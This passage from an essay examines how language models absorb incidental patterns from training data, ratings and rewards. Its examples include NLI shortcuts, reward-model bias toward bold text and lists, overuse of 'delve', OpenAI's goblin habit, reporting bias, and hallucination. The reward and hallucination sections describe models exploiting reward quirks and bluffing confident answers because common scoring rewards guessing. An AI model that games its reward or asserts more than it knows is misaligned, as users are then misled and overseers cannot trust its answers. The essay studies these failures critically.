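Later researchers mostly changed the training instead, partly because *HypoNLI* (2020) judged that collecting better examples would take more time and money. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2019) sets a different goal for the model. Let $P$ be the premise, $H$ the hypothesis and $y$ the label. Ordinary training increases $\log p(y\mid P,H)$, the probability of the right label given both sentences. The revised goal is to increase

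$$\log p(y\mid P,H)-\log p(y\mid H),$$

which gives credit only for what the premise adds. Suppose that the word "nobody" already makes "false" 90% likely, and the premise raises this to 92%. The model gains only $\ln(0.92/0.90)\approx 0.02$. If the hypothesis alone leaves the three labels equally likely and the premise raises the right one to 92%, the gain is about 1.02. In practice a second classifier estimates $p(y\mid H)$, and training pushes the main model to represent the hypothesis in a way that makes this second classifier fail.

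*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) finds that "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" still predict contradictions in the data, and gives less weight in training to examples that can be labelled from the hypothesis alone. Leaving out that correction lowered accuracy on SNLI by only 0.2 percentage points. But SNLI's test questions contain the same shortcuts, so accuracy on them is a poor measure of whether a model has stopped relying on those shortcuts.

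Replacing the workers with language models doesn't remove the artefacts either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that a classifier can also label machine-written hypotheses without the premise. A classifier trained on one language model's hypotheses is much more accurate on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI. Language models have no financial incentive to rush, so haste may not be the whole explanation. The task itself may encourage these patterns, or the models may have learned them from human examples.

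These models only reproduce the artefact. Their output is one of three labels, so it can't include advice that contradictions ought to contain "not". Gururangan and colleagues also tested them only on sentences that workers had written for the same task, so the results don't show whether the shortcuts carry over to other writing.

### Bold text and lists

Raters who compare chatbot answers leave similar traces, but with them the model that learns the shortcut goes on to train another model. A reward model usually learns its scores from the assumption that

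$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}},$$

where $r$ is the score. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, and the chance rises as the gap widens. The raters' reasons appear nowhere in this formula. If good answers tend to contain lists, a reward model can fit the ratings partly by rewarding lists. This is the same confusion as in the driving example, where the learner braked because the brake light was on.

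To find out what raters respond to, someone has to change one feature and leave the rest alone. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a farmer who wants to know how a lawn sprinkler affects a slippery pavement. Both the sprinkler's use and the rain vary with the seasons, so watching the pavement whenever the sprinkler happens to be on mixes up their effects. The farmer learns more by switching the sprinkler on regardless of the season.

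In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) studied how both people and models judge chatbot answers. In about 50,000 comparisons by users of a public website, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160. But longer answers may be better for other reasons. So for each of several kinds of formatting, they also made 200 pairs of answers that were identical except that the formatting had been removed from one, and had various models judge them. A judge that ignored formatting would favour the formatted version about 50% of the time.

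| Judge | Bold | Lists | Emojis |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | 97.0% | 93.5% | 70.5% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% |

OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX that other researchers retrained to remove several biases. Formatting was not one of the biases they targeted, and the model's preference for lists became stronger.

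A reward model can learn such a preference from very little data. Zhang and colleagues trained one on comparisons after removing every answer with a list, and it favoured lists 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the answer with a list always won. When these made up 0.14% of the data, at most about 100 pairs, the model favoured lists 71.5% of the time. At 0.7%, it did so 77.5% of the time. A few raters who prefer lists could presumably have a similar effect, as long as nothing else in the data contradicted them.

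Some of this preference may be genuine, since bold text and lists can make an answer easier to read. But the rating instructions seem to matter too. Formatting biases were weaker in a dataset with separate scores for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions than in datasets of overall preferences. GPT-4 gave the separate scores, so this is only indirect evidence about people.

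Reward models come closer than Whisper to treating a pattern as a norm, because they grade answers. Giving an otherwise identical answer a lower score for lacking bold text resembles correcting a person who departs from the pattern. But a reward model uses the same scale for everything it marks down, whether a falsehood or a plain paragraph, so a low score doesn't show that it treats plain text as an error. GPT-4 could at least be told that raters had favoured bold text because they were skimming, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether that would change its verdicts.

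### "Delve"

Raters' preferences may also explain why chatbots overuse some words. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) searched 26.7 million PubMed abstracts and found that "delves" rose from 0.21 occurrences per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. They identified 21 words, including "intricate" and "underscores", that had become much more common for no obvious reason and that ChatGPT-3.5 also used more often than human authors did. They then tested several possible causes.

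If the words came from the pretraining text, they should be common there. OpenAI keeps that text secret, so Juzek and Ward examined scientific abstracts, news and Wikipedia instead, and found the words far rarer than in ChatGPT's abstracts. That makes pretraining an unlikely explanation, though they still suspect it plays some part.

To test whether the model's design was responsible, they compared two versions of Meta's Llama 2 that share a design but differ in post-training. They measured how unpredictable 10,000 human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewrites of them were to each version. For the base version, the two sets were about equally unpredictable (1.62 for the human text and 1.63 for ChatGPT's). For the post-trained version, ChatGPT's text was more predictable (0.89, compared with 1.05 for the human text). Post-training is therefore probably the cause. But ChatGPT's abstracts differ from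 human ones in many ways besides these words, so the test provides little evidence about "delve" in particular.

Juzek and Ward also tested a theory they attribute to the journalist Alex Hern, that "delve" comes from the raters' local English, such as Nigerian English. They looked for their 21 words in a collection that covers many national varieties of English and found no support for the theory. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the collection holds only about a million words for most countries, and all forms of "delve" combined occurred about once per million words in PubMed in 2020. If Nigerians used the word five times as often, the Nigerian sample would contain about five examples, which would be hard to distinguish from chance.

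The first experiment also did not show that raters like these words. The 201 participants, all in India, had no significant preference between abstracts with and without them, and tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence. Some participants had probably learned to associate the word with chatbots.

A second study gives better evidence about post-training. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had a base and a post-trained version of Llama 3.2 complete nearly 10,000 half-finished abstracts. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 per million words in the base version to 124.9 in the post-trained one, and "nuanced" from 0.6 to 51.4. The base figure for "nuanced" reflects only one or two occurrences, so the exact increase means little, but the overall pattern is clear. Of the 814 words that the post-trained version used significantly more than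 the base version, 813 were also more common in its output than in the human originals.

They then asked 400 people in English-speaking parts of the Global South, 90% of them in Africa, to choose between abstracts with many such words and abstracts with few. The participants preferred the abstracts with many by 52.4% to 47.6%.

This result is less secure than Juzek and Ward suggest in calling it highly significant. Their main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. A second analysis allows for differences between people and between abstracts, but it tests whether the 52.4% differs from zero instead of from 50%, the relevant comparison. Its figures put the result only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, which could easily be chance. The experiment also didn't test "delve", because Juzek and Ward removed abstracts with the best-known chatbot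 words. And when the wordier abstract contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, people preferred the other abstract.

It is unclear whether dialect, age or the rating task explains the raters' taste. Most of the words were already becoming more common before chatbots, and raters tend to be young, so the ratings may have sped up an ordinary change in the language. Alternatively, raters who skim unfamiliar text may take impressive words as a sign of quality. The experiment gives a hint of this, because 158 of its 400 participants were excluded for missing instructions, placed in the middle of an abstract to check their attention, to click a particular button. If many of the companies' raters read as carelessly, the excluded participants may have been the ones most like them.

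Models use these words far more often than the scientific writing they imitate. This shows a habit, but not that models treat the words as a norm, because the studies had models write or continue abstracts rather than correct them. A better test would be to give a model an abstract that says "examines" and ask it to fix only the errors. If it changed the word to "delves into", it would be treating its own habit as a standard for other writers.

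### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Even a preference as weak as 52.4%, if it is real, might produce the changes in Llama's vocabulary, because training can magnify it in at least two ways.

In the reward model's formula, a 52.4% chance of winning corresponds to a score gap of $\ln(0.524/0.476)\approx 0.096$. According to the earlier formula for training on ratings, training then multiplies the odds of writing the preferred version by $e^{0.096/\beta}$, so a smaller $\beta$ lets training change the model more. Suppose the model originally writes that version 10% of the time.

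| $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | New share of answers |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 23% |
| 0.05 | 6.8 | 43% |
| 0.01 | about 15,000 | over 99.9% |

These settings are realistic. Zhang and colleagues used 0.1 in one training method and started at 0.01 in another. Developers normally stop training long before a model reaches the limit that the formula describes, but the table shows the direction in which continued training moves the model.

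The other kind of magnification comes from selecting the highest-scoring answers. When two answers are otherwise equally good, the reward model always scores the wordier one higher, even though the raters were almost evenly split. Many training methods then use only the ranking. Zhang and colleagues, for example, had a model write five answers to each question and trained it to prefer the highest-scoring answer over the lowest-scoring one. If 10% of answers contain a list, and the reward model scores lists higher when everything else is equal, then lists would appear in 41% of the highest-scoring answers, because the chance that at least one of the five has a list is $1-0.9^5$. In practice the answers also differ in quality, which weakens the effect, but adding a list is much easier than improving an argument.

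Their results fit this account. The version of Llama 3 they started with already tended to use bold text and lists, and training with each of the four reward models made it use both more often. This happened even with the reward model trained without formatted examples, which had only a mild preference for bold text (57.5%).

### OpenAI's goblins

Outsiders usually can't trace a chatbot's verbal habit to the reward that caused it, because companies don't publish their rewards. An exception is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which explains why the company's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors.

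OpenAI first measured the habit after launching GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. The habit was worse by GPT-5.4, and employees noticed that it was concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. This setting accounted for 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", so the word was nearly 80 times as frequent there as elsewhere.

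The instructions for that personality asked for playful language and did not mention goblins. But OpenAI had used a reward to encourage the style during post-training. When employees compared answers to the same tasks, they found that the reward unintentionally tended to favour those with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the data sets they examined.

OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy setting, but the habit spread beyond it. As mentions of goblins increased under that setting during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. Some of the model's answers also went into the examples for later training, where OpenAI found many goblins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Its next model would therefore have learned the habit partly from text written by an earlier one. OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the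 creatures out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy setting.

OpenAI is describing its own mistake, and it gives percentages without the underlying data. It doesn't report training a model without the reward to see whether the goblins disappeared. But it could inspect the reward directly, which no outside study of "delve" or em dashes has been able to do. The goblins are a slightly different kind of artefact from the subtitle credits, because they come more from the company's own scoring than from any record of human writing. OpenAI doesn't say whether people's ratings shaped the reward.

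The habit clearly spread beyond its cause, since it appeared in conversations where nobody had asked for a nerdy personality. But OpenAI doesn't describe any model adding goblins to users' drafts or criticising prose that had none. The company added an instruction to suppress mentions of the creatures by GPT-5.5 in Codex, its programming tool. Like an instruction to stop using em dashes, this tested only whether the model would obey.

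## What does a model learn from what people leave out?

Omissions are harder to notice than a subtitle credit in a transcript of silence, which looks out of place. People rarely write down what everyone knows, they publish solutions without the failed attempts, and they state facts without explaining how they know them. A model trained on the remaining text may learn these gaps as if they were facts about the world or about how people think.

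Omissions fit the definition of an artefact a little awkwardly, because leaving something out is often a choice. A shopper who writes "I bought some bananas" has chosen, at least by habit, not to mention their colour. But nobody chooses what proportion of the bananas mentioned in print are described as green. That proportion results from many separate decisions about what was worth saying, and it is a poor guide to how many bananas in shops are green.

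### What goes without saying

In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) gave the name *reporting bias* to the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. They counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. In descriptions of people, "was late" appeared 15 times as often as "was on time".

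Nobody knows the true frequency of most events, but governments count accidents. The table compares American figures for 2006 with the number of times the web text mentions each kind of crash.

| | Crashes | Miles travelled per crash | Mentions in web text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 387,562 | 1,748,832 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 122,209 | 269,158 |
| Plane | 83 | 79,746,988 | 603,933 |

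There were about 1,200 motorcycle crashes for every plane crash, yet people wrote about plane crashes more than twice as often. The comparison is rough because the web text covers more than one year and one country, but that could hardly explain a gap this large.

Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons for reporting bias. The first comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who observed that speakers try to be as informative as necessary and no more. If readers would assume that a pencil is yellow, a writer mentions its colour only when it is something else, such as blue. The second is that people write about what interests them. A program that takes text at face value can therefore reach badly wrong conclusions. Cyc, a large database of common-sense knowledge, once yielded the conclusion that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because everyone it included from that period was.

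Programs of that time extracted facts by counting sentences. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) tested whether neural language models have the same weakness, using the colours of 521 everyday objects. They asked paid workers how often each object comes in each of eleven colours, then compared the answers with phrase counts from Google Books and with how 14 text-only models completed sentences such as "Most bananas are...".

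In the books, "green banana" is 4.3 times as common as "yellow banana". Writers put a colour word before the names of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, 5.6% of the time, compared with 20.3% for objects that come in any colour, such as shirts. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement, the best models' colours scored about 63 against the phrase counts and only 40 to 43 against people's answers.

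Paik and colleagues conclude that reporting bias inherently limits what a model can learn from text alone. Their figures support a weaker claim. The best version of RoBERTa, one of the models, agreed with people slightly better than the phrase counts did, so it had corrected some of the bias. The bias should also hurt the models most on objects with one typical colour, but they did almost as well on these (40.1) as on objects of any colour (42.9). Pictures did help. A small add-on program trained to read colours out of each model scored 63.9 with CLIP, which had learned from images and captions, and 54.9 with the best text-only model.

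Text also contains indirect evidence of what people leave unsaid. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "both my legs hurt" presupposes that a person has two legs, and that "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. A program that counts phrases misses these implications. Training encourages a language model to learn them, because it can't predict the words after "I dropped the glass, but" very well without information about what usually happens to dropped glasses.

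Current chatbots readily say that bananas are yellow. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) treats the omission of common sense from text as a solved problem, and credits the large collections of common-sense statements that researchers built to fill the gap. It focuses on models that handle images, because people also leave out the obvious when they caption photographs. As its title indicates, it concludes that scale alone won't solve this.

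Recent models still overlook obvious things in use. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue et al., 2026) tested 12 models on everyday problems with an unstated requirement, such as having to bring the car to the car wash. Irrelevant numbers in the question led the models to calculate, and the more numbers there were, the more often the models missed the requirement. But when the researchers asked about the requirement separately, the models often identified it correctly. The paper doesn't attribute the failure to reporting bias, and its result counts against a simple version of that explanation, in which the model never learned the fact. It remains possible that models seldom apply such facts because people seldom write down that they are applying them.

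### Solutions without the search

Mathematicians cross things out, and programmers delete code that didn't work. Readers get the version that did. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, suggested that someone who saw only correct solutions might conclude that people must solve problems in one clean pass. They tested whether the missing attempts matter by using Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, the two kinds of record might look like this:

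```
Clean solution:   30 - 25 = 5,  5 + 3 = 8,  8 x 4 = 32.

With the search:  30 + 4 = 34,  34 - 3 = 31.
                  31 and 25 can't make 32. Go back.
                  30 - 25 = 5,  5 + 3 = 8,  8 x 4 = 32.
```

Researchers trained two small models from scratch on the same 500,000 problems. They trained one on only the shortest correct solution to each problem, and the other on the whole search written out by simple solving programs, which found an answer only 57% of the time. The model trained on searches solved 51.27% of new problems, compared with 25.73% for the model trained on solutions, even though the searches contained far fewer correct answers.

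Part of that advantage comes from the scoring. Gandhi and colleagues counted the searching model as successful if the correct solution appeared anywhere in its answer, which could include many combinations, while the other model had learned to make a single attempt. But trying many combinations is also the practical benefit of searching. A more serious limitation is that the searches came from programs playing one number game, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much is lost when ordinary text leaves out drafts.

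Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues came closer to that question in a follow-up, *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025). They took two existing models of similar size, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, and trained both on Countdown by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces its own attempts and the training program rewards the successful ones. Both models started at a similar low level, but after identical training Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%.

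The researchers looked for four habits in the models' answers: checking a result, abandoning a failed approach, setting an intermediate goal, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four before training began, while Llama showed them much less. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does at least occasionally. A reward for em dashes, for example, has no effect on a model that never writes one.

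To test whether the habits caused the difference, the researchers first trained Llama briefly on worked examples that contained them. Llama then matched Qwen after the same reinforcement learning. When the examples instead contained meaningless placeholder text of the same length, its score stayed at 30% to 35%, so extra room to write was not enough. Examples that used the habits but reached wrong answers worked just as well as correct ones.

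The researchers then examined 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical text and found that checking and backtracking were rare. They selected documents that did contain the habits, had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers, and continued Llama's pretraining on the result. Llama again matched Qwen after reinforcement learning. A second copy of Llama, trained on rewritten documents with little sign of the habits, improved much less. Since the same model had rewritten both sets, its style can't explain the difference. This is good evidence that a lack of corrections in training text can limit a model's improvement, at least for two small models and one game. It doesn't explain how Qwen acquired the habits.

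Reasoning models, which write out a long working before they answer, have made the gap in the record matter less. DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, made the method widely known. According to Gandhi and colleagues, R1 showed that fairly simple reinforcement learning could bring out searching behaviour of this kind. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly, on the question of how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten attempts, V3 answered two or three. R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and found the one D.

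A developer therefore no longer needs a record of people's failed attempts if the model makes a few useful attempts itself and a program can check which ones succeeded. This is easy for arithmetic but much harder for a condolence letter or career advice, where the drafts are missing and there is no answer to check against.

The written reasoning that such training produces is also a doubtful guide to how people think. Early on, Qwen wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later in training, it mostly dropped the remarks and tried one combination after another until one worked. The training rewarded it for reaching the target, not for sounding like a person working on a problem.

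The models trained on clean solutions had only acquired a habit, and none of this shows that a model treats a clean solution as the *proper* way to solve a problem. A better test for a norm would be to have a model grade a correct student answer that has two abandoned attempts above it, and see whether it takes off points for the attempts.

### Writers who knew more

The third thing writers leave out is what they knew. Someone who writes "The meeting has moved to Thursday" gives the day but usually doesn't mention the phone call in which they heard about it. The AI researcher Leo Gao argues in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* that imitating such sentences teaches a model to invent things. Gao counts text prediction as a case of *behavioural cloning*, the simplest form of imitation, in which a model learns to predict what a person did next.

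Let $h$ be the fact that the writer knew and the model doesn't. The model's best prediction of the sentence $x$ is

$$P(x)=\sum_h P(x\mid h)\,P(h).$$

Producing a sentence from this formula gives the same results as picking a value of $h$ at random, according to how likely each one is, and then writing as a person who knew it would write. If the five weekdays are equally likely, the model will name each one a fifth of the time. It will sound certain every time because the people it learned from were certain. They had little need to write "I think" or ask which day, so the model will do so only as often as they did.

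The same thing happens with skills. A person who is good at mental arithmetic rarely uses a calculator, and a model that copies this will use one too rarely if its own arithmetic is worse. Conversely, a model that knows more than the person will look up things it already knows, and may then ignore them to reach the person's poorer decision. Gao considers this less dangerous. Developers could try to give the model everything the writer knew, but most exchanges leave a lot unstated, and if the developers forget something, the model's behaviour won't show it.

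Once a model has written "Thursday", the word becomes part of the text it continues. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that the model may then treat its own guess as evidence. In the paper's example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records leave out that the expert was told where the prize was.

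If the expert opens box 1, the model can work out where the prize must be. The expert opens box 1 with probability 1 if the prize is there and 0 if it isn't, so

$$P(\text{prize in 1}\mid\text{expert opens 1})=\frac{1\times\frac12}{1\times\frac12+0\times\frac12}=1.$$

Now the model has to choose a box itself. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks box 1 with probability ½. If it then applies the rule it learned from the records, it becomes certain that box 1 holds the prize before anyone has looked inside. The correct calculation takes into account that the model would have been just as likely to pick box 1 if the prize were elsewhere:

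$$P(\text{prize in 1}\mid\text{model opens 1})=\frac{\frac12\times\frac12}{\frac12\times\frac12+\frac12\times\frac12}=\frac12.$$

Ortega and colleagues call the first answer a delusion. One might expect experience to correct it quickly, but a second example of theirs suggests otherwise. A slot machine has five arms, and the best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert is a little careless and pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. It began by giving arm 3 a 20% chance of being the best, and the loss should lower this to about 8%. But a model that treats its own choice as an expert's raises it to

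$$\frac{0.6\times0.25}{0.6\times0.25+4\times(0.1\times0.75)}=\frac13.$$

The model's confidence in arm 3 goes up after a loss because it treats its own choice as stronger evidence than the result. In one of the three runs that Ortega and colleagues print, such a model pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. Another run settled mainly on a different wrong arm, and the third happened to find the right one. When the model didn't count its own choices as evidence, all three runs ended up mostly on the best arm. These six short runs only illustrate the calculation, which doesn't depend on them.

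A chatbot does the equivalent when it makes up a detail and builds on it in later sentences. If it makes up Thursday as the day of a meeting, it may add that the agenda is due on Wednesday, because people who wrote the first kind of sentence knew enough to write the second. A later model can also build on the made-up detail if someone publishes the answer and it enters that model's training data. Ortega and colleagues describe this only in an imagined conversation, where a fast-food chatbot keeps going back to cheeseburgers after the customer has corrected it. They don't measure the effect in a real language model, and they say it should be negligible when the other available information makes the hidden fact clear. For example, a user could remove most of the problem by pasting in the email about the meeting.

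More text of the same kind doesn't fix this problem, because all of it lacks the fact that informed the writers, just as it lacks their intentions. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model make its own choice and then having an expert say what the right choice would have been. Post-training partly does this, since people judge answers that the model wrote itself, but it helps only if the judges can tell that the model was guessing.

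### Rewards for guessing

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, argue that a language model would produce errors even if its training text contained none, and that the usual tests then discourage it from admitting ignorance. This explanation of invented facts doesn't mention what writers knew. To illustrate the problem, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

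In the first half of their argument, Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with recognising them. A model gives every statement a probability, so one can also use it to classify statements, counting those above some threshold as valid. They prove that a model's error rate in writing is at least twice its error rate in classifying, apart from two correction terms that are usually small. For facts that follow a pattern, such as spelling, the classification can be nearly perfect. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can't classify one it has never seen.

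A method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate how many birthdays a model has never seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, then about 20% of the birthdays that come up next will be new. A model that has matched the frequencies in its training text will therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know" more often, but then it would no longer match the text.

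Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with even a 1% chance of being right does better on average by guessing. Of ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave partial credit. They propose stating in each question how confident the model must be to answer. If the required confidence is $t$, the model loses $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. At 90% the penalty is nine points, so guessing raises the model's expected score only when it is more than 90% sure.

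Gao's claim that imitation is miscalibrated is compatible with Kalai and colleagues' report that models are often well calibrated after pretraining, because they use the term differently. Kalai and colleagues compare the probabilities a model gives to statements with how often those statements occur or are correct. Gao is concerned with what a model asserts in a single answer. The model that names each weekday a fifth of the time has exactly the right probabilities, but each time it names a day, it asserts more than it knows.

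The accounts mostly fit together. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a model will lack a fact, and Gao explains why it then writes in the voice of someone who has it. Their mathematical model includes writers who say "I don't know", and a system that matches the text says it as often as those writers did, regardless of what the system itself knows. Their point about tests also corrects Gao, who expects reinforcement learning to encourage calibration because overconfidence earns less reward. That is true only if the scoring penalises wrong answers. The usual scoring doesn't, so reinforcement learning would encourage the model to bluff.

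The two explanations disagree about facts that depend on who is asking, and for these Gao and Ortega's is better. Kalai and colleagues assume that the question determines which answers are valid, as it does for Einstein's birthday. Under that assumption, a model that matched its training text perfectly would make no errors. But the answer to "What day is the meeting?" varies between offices, so a model could match everything people have ever written in reply and still be wrong for most of the people who ask.

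Their accounts also differ over errors in the record. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a fact is anything the source documents could contain. By that definition, "vegetative electron microscopy" is a fact. The 2025 paper separates truth from frequency, but its proofs assume error-free text, and it covers copied mistakes only briefly, under the heading "garbage in, garbage out".

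Changing the tests would help with both kinds of missing knowledge. Penalising wrong answers would be enough for birthdays. For meetings, the tests would also need to include questions that can't be answered from the information given, and mark any definite answer wrong.

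## How do incidental habits become real norms?

A model that corrects a blogger's double hyphens treats a program's output as a rule that people hold. One objection is that people do much the same. They copy what somebody happened to do, come to see it as the proper way, and scold anyone who does it differently. If so, some artefacts may be norms that haven't caught on yet. Psychologists have tested how readily children treat an incidental action as a rule, and which cues stop them.

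### What infants copy

Even infants don't copy everything. In *Fourteen- to 18-month-old infants differentially imitate intentional and accidental actions* (Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello, 1998), 20 infants watched an adult do things to objects that produced an interesting result. The adult said "There!" after some actions and "Woops!" after others. The infants then copied almost twice as many "There!" actions as "Woops!" actions. They may have understood which actions the adult meant to do, or they may only have preferred the ones with the happier tone of voice.

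A better-known experiment suggested that infants also consider what an adult was free to do. *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, by Gergely, Bekkering and Király, describes an adult who bent down and switched on a lamp with her forehead. Some infants could see that her hands were free. Others saw her pretend to be cold and hold a blanket around herself with both hands. A week later, 69% of the infants who had seen free hands tried their own foreheads on the lamp, compared with 21% of those who had seen the blanket. The researchers proposed that the infants assumed an adult with free hands must have had some reason to use her head, whereas the adult in the blanket had no choice.

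A typist without a dash key is like the adult in the blanket. A learner who could see the keyboard, and who reasoned as these infants supposedly did, would conclude that the typist was using two hyphens in place of something else.

But the infants probably didn't reason this way. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, suspected that the blanket simply distracted them. They first replicated the original pattern, with 10 of 14 infants copying the free-handed adult and 4 of 14 copying the adult in the blanket. They then gave another 15 infants five minutes to get used to the blanket before the adult touched the lamp. This should have made it even clearer that her hands were occupied, yet 11 of the 15 copied her. To test the reverse, they put two red smiley faces beside a free-handed adult, and 8 of 15 infants copied her, but that drop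 could easily be chance.

Others think posture explains the result, because infants need their hands on the table to lean forward, and they copy more readily when the adult leans the same way. But posture doesn't account for the infants who had got used to the blanket, since the adult's hands were still under it.

Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, tested 63 infants and found that 46.2% copied the adult when the adult's hands were visible and 45.9% when a blanket covered them. The adults didn't shiver or say they were cold, so these infants had fewer clues about why the blanket was there. A replication cited in the paper did include such cues, and found that 64.7% copied when the hands were visible and 23.5% when they were covered. The blanket makes a difference in some versions of the experiment, but this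 is poor evidence that infants work out what an adult would have done with free hands. The "Woops!" result doesn't depend on this dispute.

### Steps that do nothing

Children copy actions that plainly serve no purpose. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young children and chimpanzees how to get a reward out of a puzzle box, and included some useless steps in the demonstration. When the box was opaque, both often copied every step, which was reasonable because any step might have mattered. When the box was transparent, the chimpanzees left out the steps that visibly did nothing, but the children kept them.

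Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, named this behaviour "overimitation" and tried to stop it. They first trained children aged three to five to spot pointless actions, such as stroking a plastic jar with a feather before taking out a toy. The children then watched an adult operate new objects with visible mechanisms. They still copied the useless steps, even after the adult told them to copy only the necessary ones. Lyons and colleagues concluded that the children had come to believe the steps helped make the objects work.

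On that account, overimitation is a mistake about causes. In a review, Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe a rival account, in which the child thinks the useless step is part of how the thing is done, so anyone who leaves it out is doing it wrong. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* supports something like the second account, or at least counts against the first. The objects in the study were familiar and the children had little to work out, but 62% of them copied at least one useless action. Those who copied an action later rated it as sillier than the other children did, so they can't have thought it was necessary.

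Adults also copy useless actions. For *Social Learning in the Real-World*, Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016) put a puzzle box among the public exhibits at Edinburgh Zoo. A researcher posing as a visitor opened it with a mixture of useful and useless actions, and then real visitors tried it without knowing that they were in an experiment. Most of them, including adults, copied every useless action, although nobody had taught them or asked them to.

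### A rule from one action

People can copy a useless step without expecting others to do the same. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016) tested directly for that expectation in two experiments with 48 three-year-olds each.

In each of four tasks, a child watched an adult rummage in a bag, laugh in surprise at what she found, and do something arbitrary with it. In one task, she held a branch horizontally and used its hooked end to pull a piece of bark towards her. A puppet that had been asleep then woke up, held the branch upright and pulled the bark, with practically the same result. The researchers counted the tasks in which the child protested.

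Each child saw one of three versions. In the first, the adult made eye contact, said "Look!" and performed the action for the child's benefit. In the second, a stranger at another table performed the same action on purpose but paid no attention to the child. In the third, the stranger did it by accident while looking elsewhere, and said "Oops!"

| Average number of tasks with a protest, out of four | Shown to the child | On purpose, by a stranger | By accident |
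|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Objects from the adult's own bag | 1.56 | 1.13 | 0.38 |
| Junk from a rubbish bag | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

The second row is more striking because the children had seen the adult pick the junk off a chair and put it in a rubbish bag, so nothing suggested that there was a right way to use it. Schmidt and colleagues call three-year-olds "promiscuous normativists" because the children made up norms that existed neither in the adult's mind nor in the surrounding culture.

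The label is a little strong for the results. With the junk, children who had seen a deliberate action protested in roughly one task in five. Protests included "You should not do it this way!", but also "Not like this!" and telling the adult that the puppet was doing it differently. A child who says "Not like this!" may only want the puppet to play the same game. But that wish would not obviously explain why children protested so rarely after seeing the accident.

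This is close to the proofreading test for models. The objection at the start of this section is therefore right about people. They turn incidental acts into rules from about age three, although the children rarely did so after an "Oops!"

### Which cues survive in text

| Cue in the experiments | Nearest equivalent for a typed dash | Does a published page have it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Woops!" or "Oops!" | The writer notices an unwanted conversion and presses Ctrl+Z | No, only the corrected text |
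| The adult looks elsewhere while acting | The writer never sees the change | No |
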